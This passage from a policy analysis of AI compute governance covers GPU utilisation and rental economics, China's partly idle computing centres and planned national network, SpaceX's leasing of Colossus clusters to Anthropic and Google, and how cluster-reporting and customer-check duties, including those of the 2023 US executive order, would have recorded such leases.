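Commercial traces, including several summarised in *Harvest* (2026), focus more on memory use. The best-known older one, from 2020, covers 6,500 Alibaba GPUs on 1,800 machines used for both training and inference (running finished models for users). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, later reported that its production GPUs used 42% of their memory, or 48% after it let jobs share chips. In a 2024 study of a cluster for developing language models, by contrast, half the GPUs used more than 75% of their memory. In a more recent two-week trace from a large cloud provider's inference cluster, mean memory use was 43% but the median was 29%, so a minority of heavily used chips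 raised the average. Memory use is an imperfect guide to spare capacity, since a model can fill a GPU's memory while the GPU sits idle between requests.

Alibaba tried to reduce this kind of waste. Its marketplace offers customers many models, most of which get few requests, and reserving chips for each model left 17.7% of the GPUs serving 1.35% of requests. *Aegaeon* (Xiang et al., 2025) describes a system that lets several models share a GPU and can switch between them after a single token, a fragment of a word. In a trial deployment with tens of models, the number of GPUs needed fell from 1,192 to 213. Alibaba could then use the other 979 GPUs for something else, and a regulator tracking chip sales would not have detected this. Pooling also makes it harder to keep a register of who uses which chip, because the user can change several times a minute.

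### When renting beats leaving chips idle

Published rental prices for the H100 vary with how they are measured. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions at neoclouds was $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure came from only 36 listings.

Huxiu's *Beware the Computing Bubble* (2026) describes a Chinese centre with about 1,000 chips that costs over 30 million yuan a year to operate, or about 3.4 yuan ($0.50) per chip-hour. It is unclear whether this figure includes depreciation. If it does, the true running cost is lower and the case for renting out the chips is stronger.

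Suppose an owner paid $40,000 per H100, including a share of the server and network. This is a round number for illustration. Spread evenly over five years of 8,760 hours, the purchase costs $0.91 per hour whether or not anyone uses the chip. Over three years it costs $1.52 per hour. If the owner can avoid the $0.50 running cost by switching the chip off, its profit per hour of ownership is

share of hours rented × (rent − running cost) − purchase cost per hour.

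Spread over a five-year life, a GPU's purchase cost comes to $0.91 an hour. At a rent of $2.74 an hour, each rented hour earns $2.24 after running costs, so the owner breaks even by renting the GPU out 41% of the time (0.91 ÷ 2.24).

| Rent per GPU-hour | Gain per hour over leaving the chip idle | Break-even share, five-year life | Break-even share, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.53 (median advertised price, October 2026) | $3.03 | 30% | 50% |
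| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $2.24 | 41% | 68% |
| $1.70 (one-year lease before the 2026 price rise) | $1.20 | 76% | Cannot break even |
| $1.00 (hypothetical) | $0.50 | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |

Once the owner has bought the chips, their purchase price has no bearing on whether to rent them out. At $1.00 an hour the owner never recovers its investment, but each rented hour brings in $0.50 more than it costs to run the chips, which reduces the loss. In practice, some running costs, such as staff and buildings, continue even when the chips are off. If the full $0.50 an hour in running costs continued, any rent would be better than leaving the chips idle, but the share of hours the owner must rent out at $2.74 to break even would rise from 41% to 52%.

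The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Huxiu's article suggests that AI hardware may soon need to be written off within two years. On that assumption, an owner charging $2.74 would lose a little money even with every chip rented all the time. Recent rental prices suggest a longer useful life. The H100, released in 2022, rented for 22% more in early September 2026 than a month before, according to data from the trading platform Ornn reported in Jeong (2026), *Nvidia's Older H100 Also Becomes Scarce*.

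Renting out 10,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour each leaves their owner about $196 million a year better off than leaving them idle. An owner that uses its chips itself can also earn more by renting them out, even to a competitor, as SpaceX did, if its own work is worth less than the rent. An owner with idle chips and debts to service also has little reason to turn away a customer whose identity is hard to establish. A legal duty to check customers therefore matters most when rents are low, which is also when the cost of a check takes up the largest share of the provider's margin.

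All this assumes that there is a tenant willing to pay more than the running cost. Many Chinese centres have not found one.

### China's partly empty computing centres

The building boom began in 2022 with "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national project to build data centres in western provinces, where energy is cheap, and serve customers in the east. Reuters (2025) reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. An official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, said in June 2025 that the ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. Most of these are not AI centres. Liu (2026), in *500 AI Computing Centres Across the Country*, reports that as of mid-2026 just over 500 AI centres were in use and nearly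 400 more were planned or under construction.

Liu blames the surplus on local governments and companies having different targets. Local governments judged projects by money invested, racks installed and theoretical computing power, which officials can report as soon as a site opens, while companies care about chip-hours sold and the cost of serving a model. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments expected state bodies to become the customers, so they paid little attention to actual demand.

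Private newcomers made a similar bet, encouraged by the stock market. Li (2026), in *Three Years of Hoarding Cards*, describes toy makers, dye manufacturers and film companies going into GPU rental when H100s rented for over $7 an hour. One of the first was Hongbo, a company that prints lottery tickets, whose shares rose almost 600% in 2023. In the first half of 2026 its computing revenue fell by 91%, and its main computing subsidiary's liabilities exceeded its assets. Li also cites a provider whose monthly rent for a basic server node fell from 30,000 yuan to under 6,000.

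Estimates of how much of this capacity is in use cluster around a third, but they measure different things. Four Reuters sources put utilisation at 20 to 30%, without a specified measure. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud calculated 30% by multiplying the chips' average efficiency, about 0.6 of what it should be, by their average load, about half. CAICT, according to both Liu and Huxiu, counted 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025 and 1.4 billion used, or 36.8%. Its figure includes every hour of use, however little the chips achieved. Huxiu treats these estimates as independent confirmation of one finding, but they are too different to support that.

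CAICT's count also seems to leave out much of the country's capacity. Its total of 3.8 billion chip-hours is equivalent to about 430,000 chips available for a full year. Based on official statistics, China had around 790 EFLOPS of AI computing in mid-2025 (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers). That would take about 800,000 H100s, or a larger number of the slower chips that many Chinese centres use. Either CAICT counted at most half the chips, or the official capacity figure is based on more generous peak speeds.

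Guancha's *China's Computing Surplus Is a False Premise* (2026) similarly criticises an estimate, repeated in a JPMorgan report, that up to 80% of Chinese data centres may be idle. The article distinguishes ordinary data centres from AI centres and lists five measures that people in the industry call utilisation, from the share of racks holding equipment to the share of capacity that brings in paying orders. It still concludes that many local AI centres are underused. The evidence for that is strong, because reports using different measures have found the same thing.

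The surplus is concentrated in certain places and types of centre. *Making 500 AI Computing Centres Useful and Profitable* (Guo, 2026) puts utilisation at 60 to 85% for the best centres with around a thousand chips, but at 25 to 45% for most state-owned or western ones. Centres with tens of thousands of chips have filled over 70% of their racks, but their servers run at only 25 to 40% utilisation. The west has about a third of the country's AI computing but, by market estimates, 11% of the demand. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are mostly full, while many with lesser brands are idle. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has said that almost no cards in its cloud servers are idle.

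Most of the idle two-thirds is in small or remote centres, often with chips that lack mature software. Foreign governments worried about Chinese training runs would therefore overestimate the capacity available for them if they counted all of it. Meanwhile, China's leading developers are short of good chips, and some rent access to them abroad.

### A national network to sell the surplus

The Chinese government plans to connect the centres and sell their spare capacity through shared platforms. In May 2025 the industry ministry published a plan for common standards and identifiers by 2026, and for national, regional and industry platforms, according to CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025). Two months later, Reuters reported that the ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies on a platform to sell the computing power. Chen Yili of CAICT said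 that everything would "be handed over to our cloud" for scheduling, and his slides listed 2028 as the target for standardised connections between public computing centres. An earlier plan had a goal of 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, also tried to stop the surplus growing by tightening scrutiny of new projects and barring local governments from small ones. A person familiar with its plans told Reuters that projects would need a purchase agreement and a minimum utilisation ratio. If the NDRC defines utilisation as the share of chips allocated, a local government could meet the minimum by having a state-owned company book chips and leave them idle. A minimum based on FLOP utilisation would be harder to evade, but would also penalise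 legitimate services that keep chips ready for sudden demand.

By late 2026 the state had made more progress on monitoring computing capacity than on scheduling its use. Lin (2026), in *China Achieves Integrated Monitoring of Computing Power*, reports that the industry ministry's China Computing Power Platform had connected the platforms of all 31 provincial-level regions, up from ten in August 2025. The platform's "computing supermarket" had more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 providers and about 2,000 listed products. No comparable figure for chip-hours sold has appeared. Lin lists integrated scheduling across regions among the next steps.

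A network can also reach every province without connecting every centre. The National Data Administration, a separate agency, said that its monitoring and dispatch platform covered 1,450 of the country's 2,450 EFLOPS, or 59%, at the end of July 2026, according to TMTPost's *China's AI Computing Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* (2026). Xinhua's *Building the Computing Network in the First Year of the Plan* (2026) had put the share at about 70% in mid-July. If both figures use the same definitions, builders were adding capacity faster than the agency could connect it. Builders have not slowed down since. Xinhua's *AI Computing Up 146% at End of September* (2026) reported that official capacity had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, up 146% in a year.

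Some operators report large gains from pooling. An executive at Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, told Xinhua that scheduling work across centres from a hub in Zhengzhou had raised utilisation from under 50% to full load. Sugon sells such systems, and the executive did not say which measure of utilisation he meant. But Economic Daily's November commentary, *How to Resolve Computing Shortage and Idleness* (2026), says that scheduling across regions does not yet really work.

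The government may also take a larger part in owning and running the network. Quartz (2026) reported in June that officials were still discussing a plan worth about $295 billion. Under the plan, China Mobile and China Telecom would run linked facilities, with at least 80% of hardware and software from Chinese suppliers.

### What a regulator would gain, and the technical obstacles

The network is an economic project, but it would give a regulator two useful tools. The first is a registry of where capacity is, how much of it is running and, as monitoring data accumulate, when a centre's pattern of use changes. A centre that ran at full load for two months after a year of little use would stand out. Lin's article mentions industry regulation among the intended uses of the data.

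The other is a single point of sale. If a customer rents chips from six small centres through one platform, the platform can add up the hours, whereas each centre would see only its own share. This would help detect a developer who splits a training run between providers to stay under a threshold. One identity check would also replace six, and the small centres that are worst equipped to investigate customers would no longer have to.

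These advantages apply only to sales through the platform, and centres with empty racks have the most reason to list there. Alibaba and ByteDance need all their chips and can train large models on their own clusters without selling any computing time. Rules applied at the point of sale therefore cover the capacity least suited to the largest training runs. The monitoring platform could fill this gap if it included private clusters, but showing that chips are busy doesn't reveal what model they are training. A company could also weaken the point-of-sale rules by buying hours on the platform and reselling them.

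The state would also be the regulator, seller and part-owner. A ministry that wants its network to look successful has some reason to welcome customers and little reason to disclose suspicious ones.

Combining chips from different makers is the most serious technical obstacle. Software written for Nvidia's chips must be adapted to run on Huawei's, and Guo writes that efficiency falls sharply when a network combines different types. Chen told his audience in 2025 that users would only need to specify how much computing they wanted, not which chips supplied it. That is realistic for a finished model that engineers have already adapted to each chip. In training, however, the chips must constantly exchange results and the slowest holds up the rest, so a thousand mixed chips can do much less than a thousand identical ones. A registry that added up the mixed chips' peak speeds would therefore overstate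 their usable capacity.

Distance is a problem mainly for uses that need very fast responses. The 2022 project aimed for a delay of at most 20 milliseconds by 2025, and a project manager told Reuters that many western centres had missed the target. Guo cites delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, while the most demanding services need 5 milliseconds. Self-driving cars can't wait 100 milliseconds, but someone who already waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the extra delay. A training run at a single site doesn't depend on how far away its owner is. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain why so many western centres are empty. Some connections from the west are also fast. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) gives a delay of no more than 5 milliseconds from Inner Mongolia to Beijing. Connecting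 distant sites so that they train one model together is far harder, and few customers for surplus capacity are likely to try it.

Payment is also a problem because different investors own the local platforms. Economic Daily points out that the platforms have no trusted way to measure and settle what one owes another when a job moves between them. A regulator would need the same measurements, because a centre's owner that can't prove to another owner how many chip-hours it supplied can't prove to the government how many a customer used.

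### When chips are scarce

Outside China's weaker centres, GPU rents were rising in 2026. CFi.CN's June note *B200 Rents Soar 94%* (2026) reported that one-year H100 leases had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour and that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. Buyers of 1,000 GPUs faced waits of 12 to 15 months. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reported that the cloud provider raised its on-demand prices for four types of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21% from 1 October.

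Good chips became more expensive to rent in China too. CFi.CN's *AI Computing Shortage Continues* (2026) reported in December that the monthly rent of an H100 server around Beijing had risen from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November. With eight chips to a server, that is a rise from about 11 to 16 yuan per chip-hour. Some owners of basic equipment could not cover their electricity bills in the same months.

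The shortage may last. *2026 Assessment of China's AI Computing Power Released* (Zhao, 2026) reports a forecast by the market researcher IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur that suppliers will be able to meet 71% of global demand for AI computing in 2027, down from 79% in 2024. Inspur benefits when customers expect a shortage, but the rise in rents is consistent with the forecast.

When customers expect to wait a year for chips, they stop renting by the hour and reserve capacity long in advance. Guo cites an estimate that tenants had leased 95% of the data centre capacity under construction in North America, and that about 1% of existing space was vacant. Guo compares these figures with China's 36.8%, but they aren't comparable, because the North American figures measure leased building space rather than chip use. In China, too, the provider Sharetronic won orders worth 37.5 billion yuan,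 and Huxiu reports that leading providers have orders running to 2028.

Long leases change what a rule on providers can achieve. A provider that rents by the hour to thousands of customers needs an automated identity check and will make mistakes. If one customer leases a whole site for several years, the provider knows who that customer is, and a regulator could read the contract before the first job runs. But the customer may divide the site between projects itself, leaving the provider with less information about each job than an hourly service has. A national exchange for spare chips would handle little of this business, because a fully leased site has no spare chips to list.

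## Colossus 1: a training cluster rented to competitors

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its Grok models. Construction took 122 days, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. In May it leased the whole site to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok, but kept ownership of the chips.

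### The Anthropic and Google leases

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. It expected to have more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, and it raised its customers' usage limits the same day. The companies did not disclose the price, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted.

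Anthropic needed chips quickly, and SpaceX had chips already installed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had larger supply deals with other companies, but some would take longer to deliver. The 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, for example, would only begin to arrive in 2027.

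The price became public two weeks later because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on 20 May, disclosed a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June while the company added capacity. The passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, covers chips at both Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2 site. The final prospectus of 12 June gave a total of about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings. Anthropic's tenancy had therefore grown by almost half in five weeks, at least on paper.

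Press reports valued the deal at nearly $45 billion, but Anthropic would pay that much only if neither side ended it early. Under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice to end the deal once three months had passed. Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

Google signed a similar agreement a month after Anthropic. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported that Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in all. Google would get about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs with processors and memory, and would pay a reduced rate until the end of September, according to Verdict. SpaceX had to deliver the chips by 30 September. If it was still short a month later, Google could end the agreement immediately or keep the chips it had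 for a proportionally lower fee, the trade publication PYMNTS reported. Anthropic had already taken all of Colossus 1, so Google's chips are presumably at another site.

By the autumn, SpaceX and Anthropic had amended their agreements several times. Anthropic disclosed the new terms in October while preparing its own share sale.

| | Anthropic, June 2026 terms | Anthropic, October 2026 terms | Google |
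|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Maximum total | about $45 billion | $120.5 billion | about $30 billion |
| Runs until | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Earliest date for giving notice | after three months | January and March 2027 (two agreements) | after 31 December 2026 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Under the notice clauses, both tenants could be gone by June 2027, even though the headline figures run to 2029. Other companies, or SpaceX's own researchers, could then be using the chips. For now the tenants seem to want more capacity. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Musk said in late November that Google had asked for more.

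### SpaceX's rental income

In the third quarter of 2026, one customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX did not name the customer, but Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the payments averaged about $1.68 billion a month. That is between Anthropic's old and new fees, as expected while SpaceX was still adding chips.

SpaceX's whole AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the quarter, up from $2.56 billion the quarter before, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The division also includes Grok, the social network X and the coding tool Cursor. If Bloomberg identified the customer correctly, two-thirds of the division's revenue came from one competitor.

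SpaceX's AI division brought in 52% of the company's revenue in the third quarter, but rent for computing power was only part of that. The third-quarter figures therefore don't support Udinmwen's report of 26 November, in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (2026), that SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. The claim may well have become true since. SpaceX's revenue from everything except Anthropic was about $3.2 billion a month in the third quarter, and Google's full fee began in October. Based on those figures, rent would pass half of all revenue once Anthropic was paying about $2.3 billion a month. At the full rates due in December, the two tenants would together pay about $4 billion a month, or 56% of the total.

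### Reported technical problems

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using the site for its own models. Its engineers had delays connecting Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and ageing network equipment made the delays worse. The site also contained several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer campuses used only the latest, Blackwell.

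All three problems arise because chips that train a model together must exchange results at every step before starting the next. A signal in glass fibre covers 10 miles (16 kilometres) in about 80 microseconds, so a message and its reply take at least 160 microseconds. The effect of this delay depends on how the engineers have divided the work. If a step takes ten seconds, one exchange between sites adds almost nothing, but 10,000 exchanges, each waiting for the one before, add 1.6 seconds, or 16%.

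The amount of data can be a bigger obstacle than the distance. Training a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, requires sharing 2 terabytes of updates at every step. A link that carries one terabit per second would need 16 seconds to send them, longer than the step itself. Engineers can compress the updates or send them while the chips are computing, but old equipment limits how much they can do this. A developer with better links, or with software designed for separate sites, could probably have trained one model across the campuses despite the ten miles between them.

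Mixed chips cause a different kind of delay. Colossus 1 contains H100s, H200s and newer GB200 systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*. If a cluster had 800 H100s and 200 chips that were 2.5 times as fast, its theoretical capacity would equal that of 1,300 H100s. But if every chip got the same amount of work, the fast ones would finish early and sit idle, and the cluster would perform like 1,000 H100s. Engineers can give the fast chips more work, but balancing the load is difficult because the chips also differ in memory and in their connections.

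These problems matter much less for inference. Each copy of a finished model needs only a small group of chips, which can all be of the same type, and the copies don't need to exchange results. Anthropic said the capacity would directly benefit Claude's paying subscribers, and The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the chips would mainly do inference. A site awkward for SpaceX's training runs could still be very valuable to a company with more users than it could serve.

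### Money, and SpaceX's own explanation

Musk wrote that he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because his company "had already moved training to Colossus 2", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX told investors that the deal was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity" and that it expected to sign more contracts like it. Both explanations are compatible with Bloomberg's report, since trouble with a site is one reason to move work elsewhere and leave capacity unused.

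The rent was also high. Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs comes to about $5.30 per GPU-hour, nearly twice what neoclouds were getting for an H100 in October. Google's fee comes to about $11.50 per GPU-hour, and Alderson suspects that Google is getting newer chips, which would explain at least part of the difference. Both fees also cover more than the GPUs themselves.

Alderson estimates that within about 18 months the two leases, on their original terms, would bring in the roughly $40 billion that SpaceX had spent on building its data centres. The estimate leaves out running costs and depreciation. Electricity for 300 megawatts would cost around $160 million a year at Tennessee's industrial prices, or about 1% of Anthropic's annual payments. With running costs this low relative to rent, leasing out the chips is clearly more profitable than leaving them idle. SpaceX's real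 alternative was to use them for Grok, and Alderson suspects that demand for Grok had fallen short of the capacity the company had built.

SpaceX had other motives. It filed its draft prospectus two weeks after the Anthropic deal, and large contracts attract investors. Google already owned a substantial stake in SpaceX and stood to gain from a successful share sale. Musk was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

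None of these explanations is enough by itself. Technical trouble at Colossus 1 can explain why SpaceX gave up that site, but not why it also leased chips at Colossus 2, where it was training its next model. A wish to impress investors would explain the timing in May and June, but SpaceX more than doubled its business with Anthropic after the share sale. Money probably explains most of what happened later. The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that Musk was initially reluctant to sell computing power, but that his company held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft as well. By November, according to Udinmwen, Musk was warning his engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs and that renting out chips might be more profitable than using them to develop new AI.

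In April 2026, a regulator might have classified Colossus 1 as a developer's private cluster and assumed it would remain one. SpaceX's reasons for changing the cluster's use were mostly commercial and could apply to any developer whose models are less popular than it had hoped.

### Other developers as cloud sellers

SpaceX is the clearest example of an AI developer that built clusters for itself and then became a large-scale cloud seller. Google also develops models and rents out chips, but it had a cloud business long before the current AI boom. It now supplies computing power to Anthropic and rents more from SpaceX.

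Meta would be the most likely company to follow, because it built its large stock of chips mainly for its own models and products. Epoch AI lists Meta as the only user of Prometheus, which suggests that Meta had not leased out the whole site by late November 2026, but that entry would not show a smaller rental or one at another site. Prometheus has about half the capacity of Colossus 2, so even a partial lease could give a tenant enough chips to train a very large model.

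Anthropic is moving in the opposite direction. It plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If it builds more than it needs, it too will have to rent out the spare chips or leave them idle. A law that classified companies permanently as either developers or cloud providers would soon be out of date for several of the largest.

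### Four hypothetical duties applied to the lease

The Colossus 1 lease is public because Anthropic announced it. Another owner and tenant might not disclose their lease. The table shows what four hypothetical duties would have recorded in that case. It does not describe any law in force.

| Duty | Would it have recorded the change? | Who would have reported | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners | No, because SpaceX still owned the chips | Nobody | Never |
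| Report of clusters above a certain size | Only if the form asked who used the cluster | SpaceX | July 2026 if quarterly, early 2027 if yearly |
| Customer checks by providers | Yes, but perhaps only in SpaceX's own files | SpaceX | Before Anthropic got access in May 2026 |
| Duties on developers of large models | Not unless Anthropic trained a large model there | Anthropic | At the start or end of the training run |

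A register of owners would have changed in February, when SpaceX became xAI's parent company, although the merger gave no outsider access to the machines. The entry would have stayed the same in May, when Anthropic started using the cluster. The government could add a field for the main user, but it would depend on the owner to keep it up to date.

Under a rule requiring companies to report large clusters, like the US government's 2023 order, xAI would have had to report Colossus 1 when it built the site. Any useful threshold would certainly cover its 220,000 GPUs. But the lease changed neither the number of chips nor the network between them, so a report giving only size and location would have been the same in June as in March. Deciding what counts as a cluster is also hard. A rule that added nearby campuses together would have counted Colossus 1 and its neighbours as one cluster, although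 SpaceX reportedly had trouble getting them to work as one.

A duty to check customers would have produced information soonest, because SpaceX would have had to identify Anthropic before letting it use the chips. The check would have been easy, since Anthropic is a well-known American company. But in April SpaceX was not an obvious cloud provider, so a regulator that supervised a fixed list of providers would have left it out. The duty would have to apply to anyone who gives an outsider access to a large cluster, starting with the first customer. SpaceX would also have to send the result to the government, or the record would stay in its files until an inspector asked for it. For the Google lease, the check would identify Google but not its customers.

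Rules on the developers of large models would have applied to Anthropic before and after the lease, whichever machines it used, so a change of tenant affects these rules least. The move to Memphis would not have shown up under them, however, because serving a finished model to more users doesn't add to its training compute. Anthropic could also have used the site for training. At 40% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit speed, 220,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 13 days if all of them could work on one model. Even a tenant that left after 180 days would have had time for several such runs, each triggering the duty.

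### Reporting intervals and the speed of the change

Anthropic expected to have the whole of Colossus 1 within a month of the announcement, but SpaceX's second-quarter report did not come out until 4 August, 90 days after the announcement. In it, SpaceX disclosed that an unnamed customer had supplied 19.5% of revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX did not name Anthropic in any filing after the June prospectus. The public learned the amended terms in October only because Anthropic was also selling shares. If both companies had stayed private, neither would have had to publish any of this.

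Securities law serves investors, so an AI regulator could require more detail, including tenants' names, but the reports could still go out of date quickly. SpaceX had to explain to the US Securities and Exchange Commission why it had not filed the Anthropic contracts themselves. It answered that its business did not substantially depend on them. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". A quarterly report can therefore be accurate when filed but describe the wrong tenant by the time the next one is due.

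Yearly reporting is worse because it can miss a tenant entirely. Under the June terms, a tenant could have arrived in January, trained a model and left in July. An annual form that covered only those using the site on 31 December would not list that tenant. Requiring the form to list every large tenant of the past year would fix this, but the government would still learn about the training run months after it ended.

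A government that wanted to know sooner could require the owner of a large cluster to report within, say, two weeks when an outside customer rents more than a tenth of it. SpaceX would have had to file such a report in May for Colossus 1, and probably others as Anthropic and Google rented chips elsewhere. Ordinary clouds change tenants every hour, so the rule would also need a minimum rental period. An owner might try to stay under the one-tenth limit by splitting one customer's chips among several contracts. To prevent this, the authority would have to add up all the capacity leased to companies with the same ultimate parent.

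## The 2023 US order: reporting clusters and identifying cloud customers

Two of the duties that could have recorded the Colossus 1 lease, cluster reports and customer checks, were once part of US policy. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require companies to report large clusters and very large training runs. It also told the department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report large training runs by their foreign customers. Together, the two duties would show where capacity was and who was renting some of it. They rested on different laws, which mattered after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

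### The cluster threshold in H100s

Companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order (Federal Register, 2023) set three conditions for what counted as such a cluster, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The machines had to be in a single data centre, be "transitively" connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and together have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links runs between them.

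The order set a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second but did not specify a number format. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so reaching the threshold takes about 50,500 chips with 8-bit numbers and about 101,000 with 16-bit numbers. The owner of 75,000 H100s could not tell from the text whether it had to report them. Chip makers also advertise speeds with "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a model and doubles the H100's theoretical peak speed. If those speeds counted, about 25,000 chips would reach the threshold with 8-bit numbers.

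In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), with a somewhat different definition.

| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | BIS draft rule (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One data centre | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity, operations per second | 10^20 | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
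| H100s needed at 8-bit precision | 50,500 (25,000 with sparsity) | 50,500 |
| H100s needed at 16-bit precision | 101,000 (50,500 with sparsity) | 101,000 |
| What triggers a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one, or planning to within six months |

The draft specified how to treat sparsity and said that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would have reported half its real capacity. But the draft still gave no bit length, so the owner of 75,000 H100s could not have told whether the cluster had to be reported. BIS could have solved this by using total processing performance, its own export control measure, which gives nearly the same result for an H100 at 8-bit and 16-bit precision.

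The order's threshold for models was 10^26 training operations. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, about 32,000 H100s could train such a model in 90 days, so a cluster well below the cluster threshold could train a model above the model threshold. Heim and colleagues accepted that the cluster threshold would miss some sites capable of training the most advanced models, but thought it would help the government identify the main companies.

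BIS estimated at the time that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. By November 2026, the fifth-largest site in Epoch AI's database had about 15 times the capacity needed to meet the cluster threshold at 8-bit precision. The order required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. Without updates, the cluster threshold would have covered more and more ordinary facilities, as the supercomputer limits of the 1990s did.

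### Who would have reported

BIS began with a mandatory survey in January 2024. Under the draft rule, companies would then have emailed a notification every quarter, and BIS would have replied with questions, which the companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected this to take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15, which is a small burden for firms that spend billions of dollars on chips.

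It is less clear which company would have had to report a cluster when several were involved. The draft did not define acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster, and law firms summarised the duty differently for their clients. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements On The Development, Acquisition Or Possession* (2024) describes it as a duty on "developers and owners". Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) refers to developers and "computing providers", and Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* refers to cloud companies that supply AI developers.

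These readings all point to the same company when it owns the chips it rents out and also runs them, as Amazon does. They point to different companies if one owns the chips, another operates them and a third leases the whole site for several years. The owner acquired the cluster, the operator has physical control of it, and the tenant arguably possesses it too. Three reports on one cluster would do little harm, but each company might instead assume that another had filed. BIS could have avoided this by making the chip owner responsible for reporting and requiring it to name the operator and any large tenant.

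The order covered part of this gap by placing a separate reporting duty on developers. At New Carlisle, Amazon would have reported the cluster, and Anthropic would have reported any model it trained there with more than 10^26 operations. The government could have connected the two reports only if one of them named the other company. The draft listed four topics that BIS's questions had to address: training activities and their security, control of the finished model, safety test results, and other safety or national security concerns. The draft allowed BIS to ask about tenants but did not require it to.

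A change of use could also have gone unreported. The order applied to anyone who possessed a cluster, for as long as they possessed it, whereas the draft applied to the one-time event of "coming into possession" of one. Suppose a company built a cluster, reported it, and neither expanded it nor trained a very large model. It would have confirmed in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report, and could then have stopped filing. If it rented the whole cluster to a competitor in the third year, the draft did not clearly require it to tell BIS.

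The draft changed the treatment of separate sites more. A company with two sites of 30,000 H100s each would have about 60% of the threshold capacity at each site, counted at 8-bit precision. Under the order, it would have owed no report, however closely it linked the sites, because the machines were not in one data centre. Under the draft, it would have had to add the sites' capacity together if the connection between them met the network condition.

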